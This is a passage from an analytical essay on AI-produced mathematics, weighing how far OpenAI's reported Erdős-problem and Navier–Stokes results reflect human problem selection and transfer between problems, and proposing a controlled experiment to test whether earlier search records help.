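These results barely weaken the objection that the problems were supplied to the systems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) traced AI's greatest mathematical successes up to then to questions posed by Paul Erdős. djbinder's list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so it counts successes on problems that people already considered important. The success rate also depends on which problems are selected. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, about five times the October figure.

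OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September, also began with a human choice. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and the proof shows that they can. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it started the project after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that a problem is within reach.

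OpenAI tried its model on all six open Millennium problems and a few others. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Even people who knew the model well couldn't predict from its earlier work what it would do on these problems.

### Whether one problem helped with another

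The Navier–Stokes project used up to 10,000 agents at once, which found the proof in about 88 hours. According to figures Willison quotes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is about 48,000 tokens written for every message sent, so the messages probably contained only a small part of what the agents had worked out. The agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems.

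The agents clearly shared a lot within the problem, but the totals don't show what they shared or whether anything useful passed between groups working on different problems. OpenAI could check whether the messages that led to the proof contain ideas from another problem. Repeating the project with communication between those groups switched off would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

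The October release contains clearer examples of one result helping with another. One proof concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that this proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spaced.

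This is real progress from one problem to the next, but a theorem is a finished solution, and any mathematician can use it without having gained better judgment. It is also unclear how the results reached the agents that used them, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A person may have supplied the earlier theorem, as the FunSearch researchers supplied a better skeleton.

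Training could also have carried experience from one problem to another. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. OpenAI says, in the statement that Willison quotes, that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before its release. The company thinks its models probably did not benefit from anonymised data on how the two mathematicians had used its tools, but it leaves the possibility open. If those data did help, search records would have improved a later model, but much of the judgment in those records would have come from the two mathematicians.

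The problems left over from October would allow a direct test. OpenAI could give one copy of the model its records from the 372 problems it solved, give another copy none, and have both work on the same sample of the roughly 3,600 others. The records would have to exclude any theorem that solves one of the new problems outright. If the copy with the records solved more problems at the same cost, the records from earlier problems would have helped.
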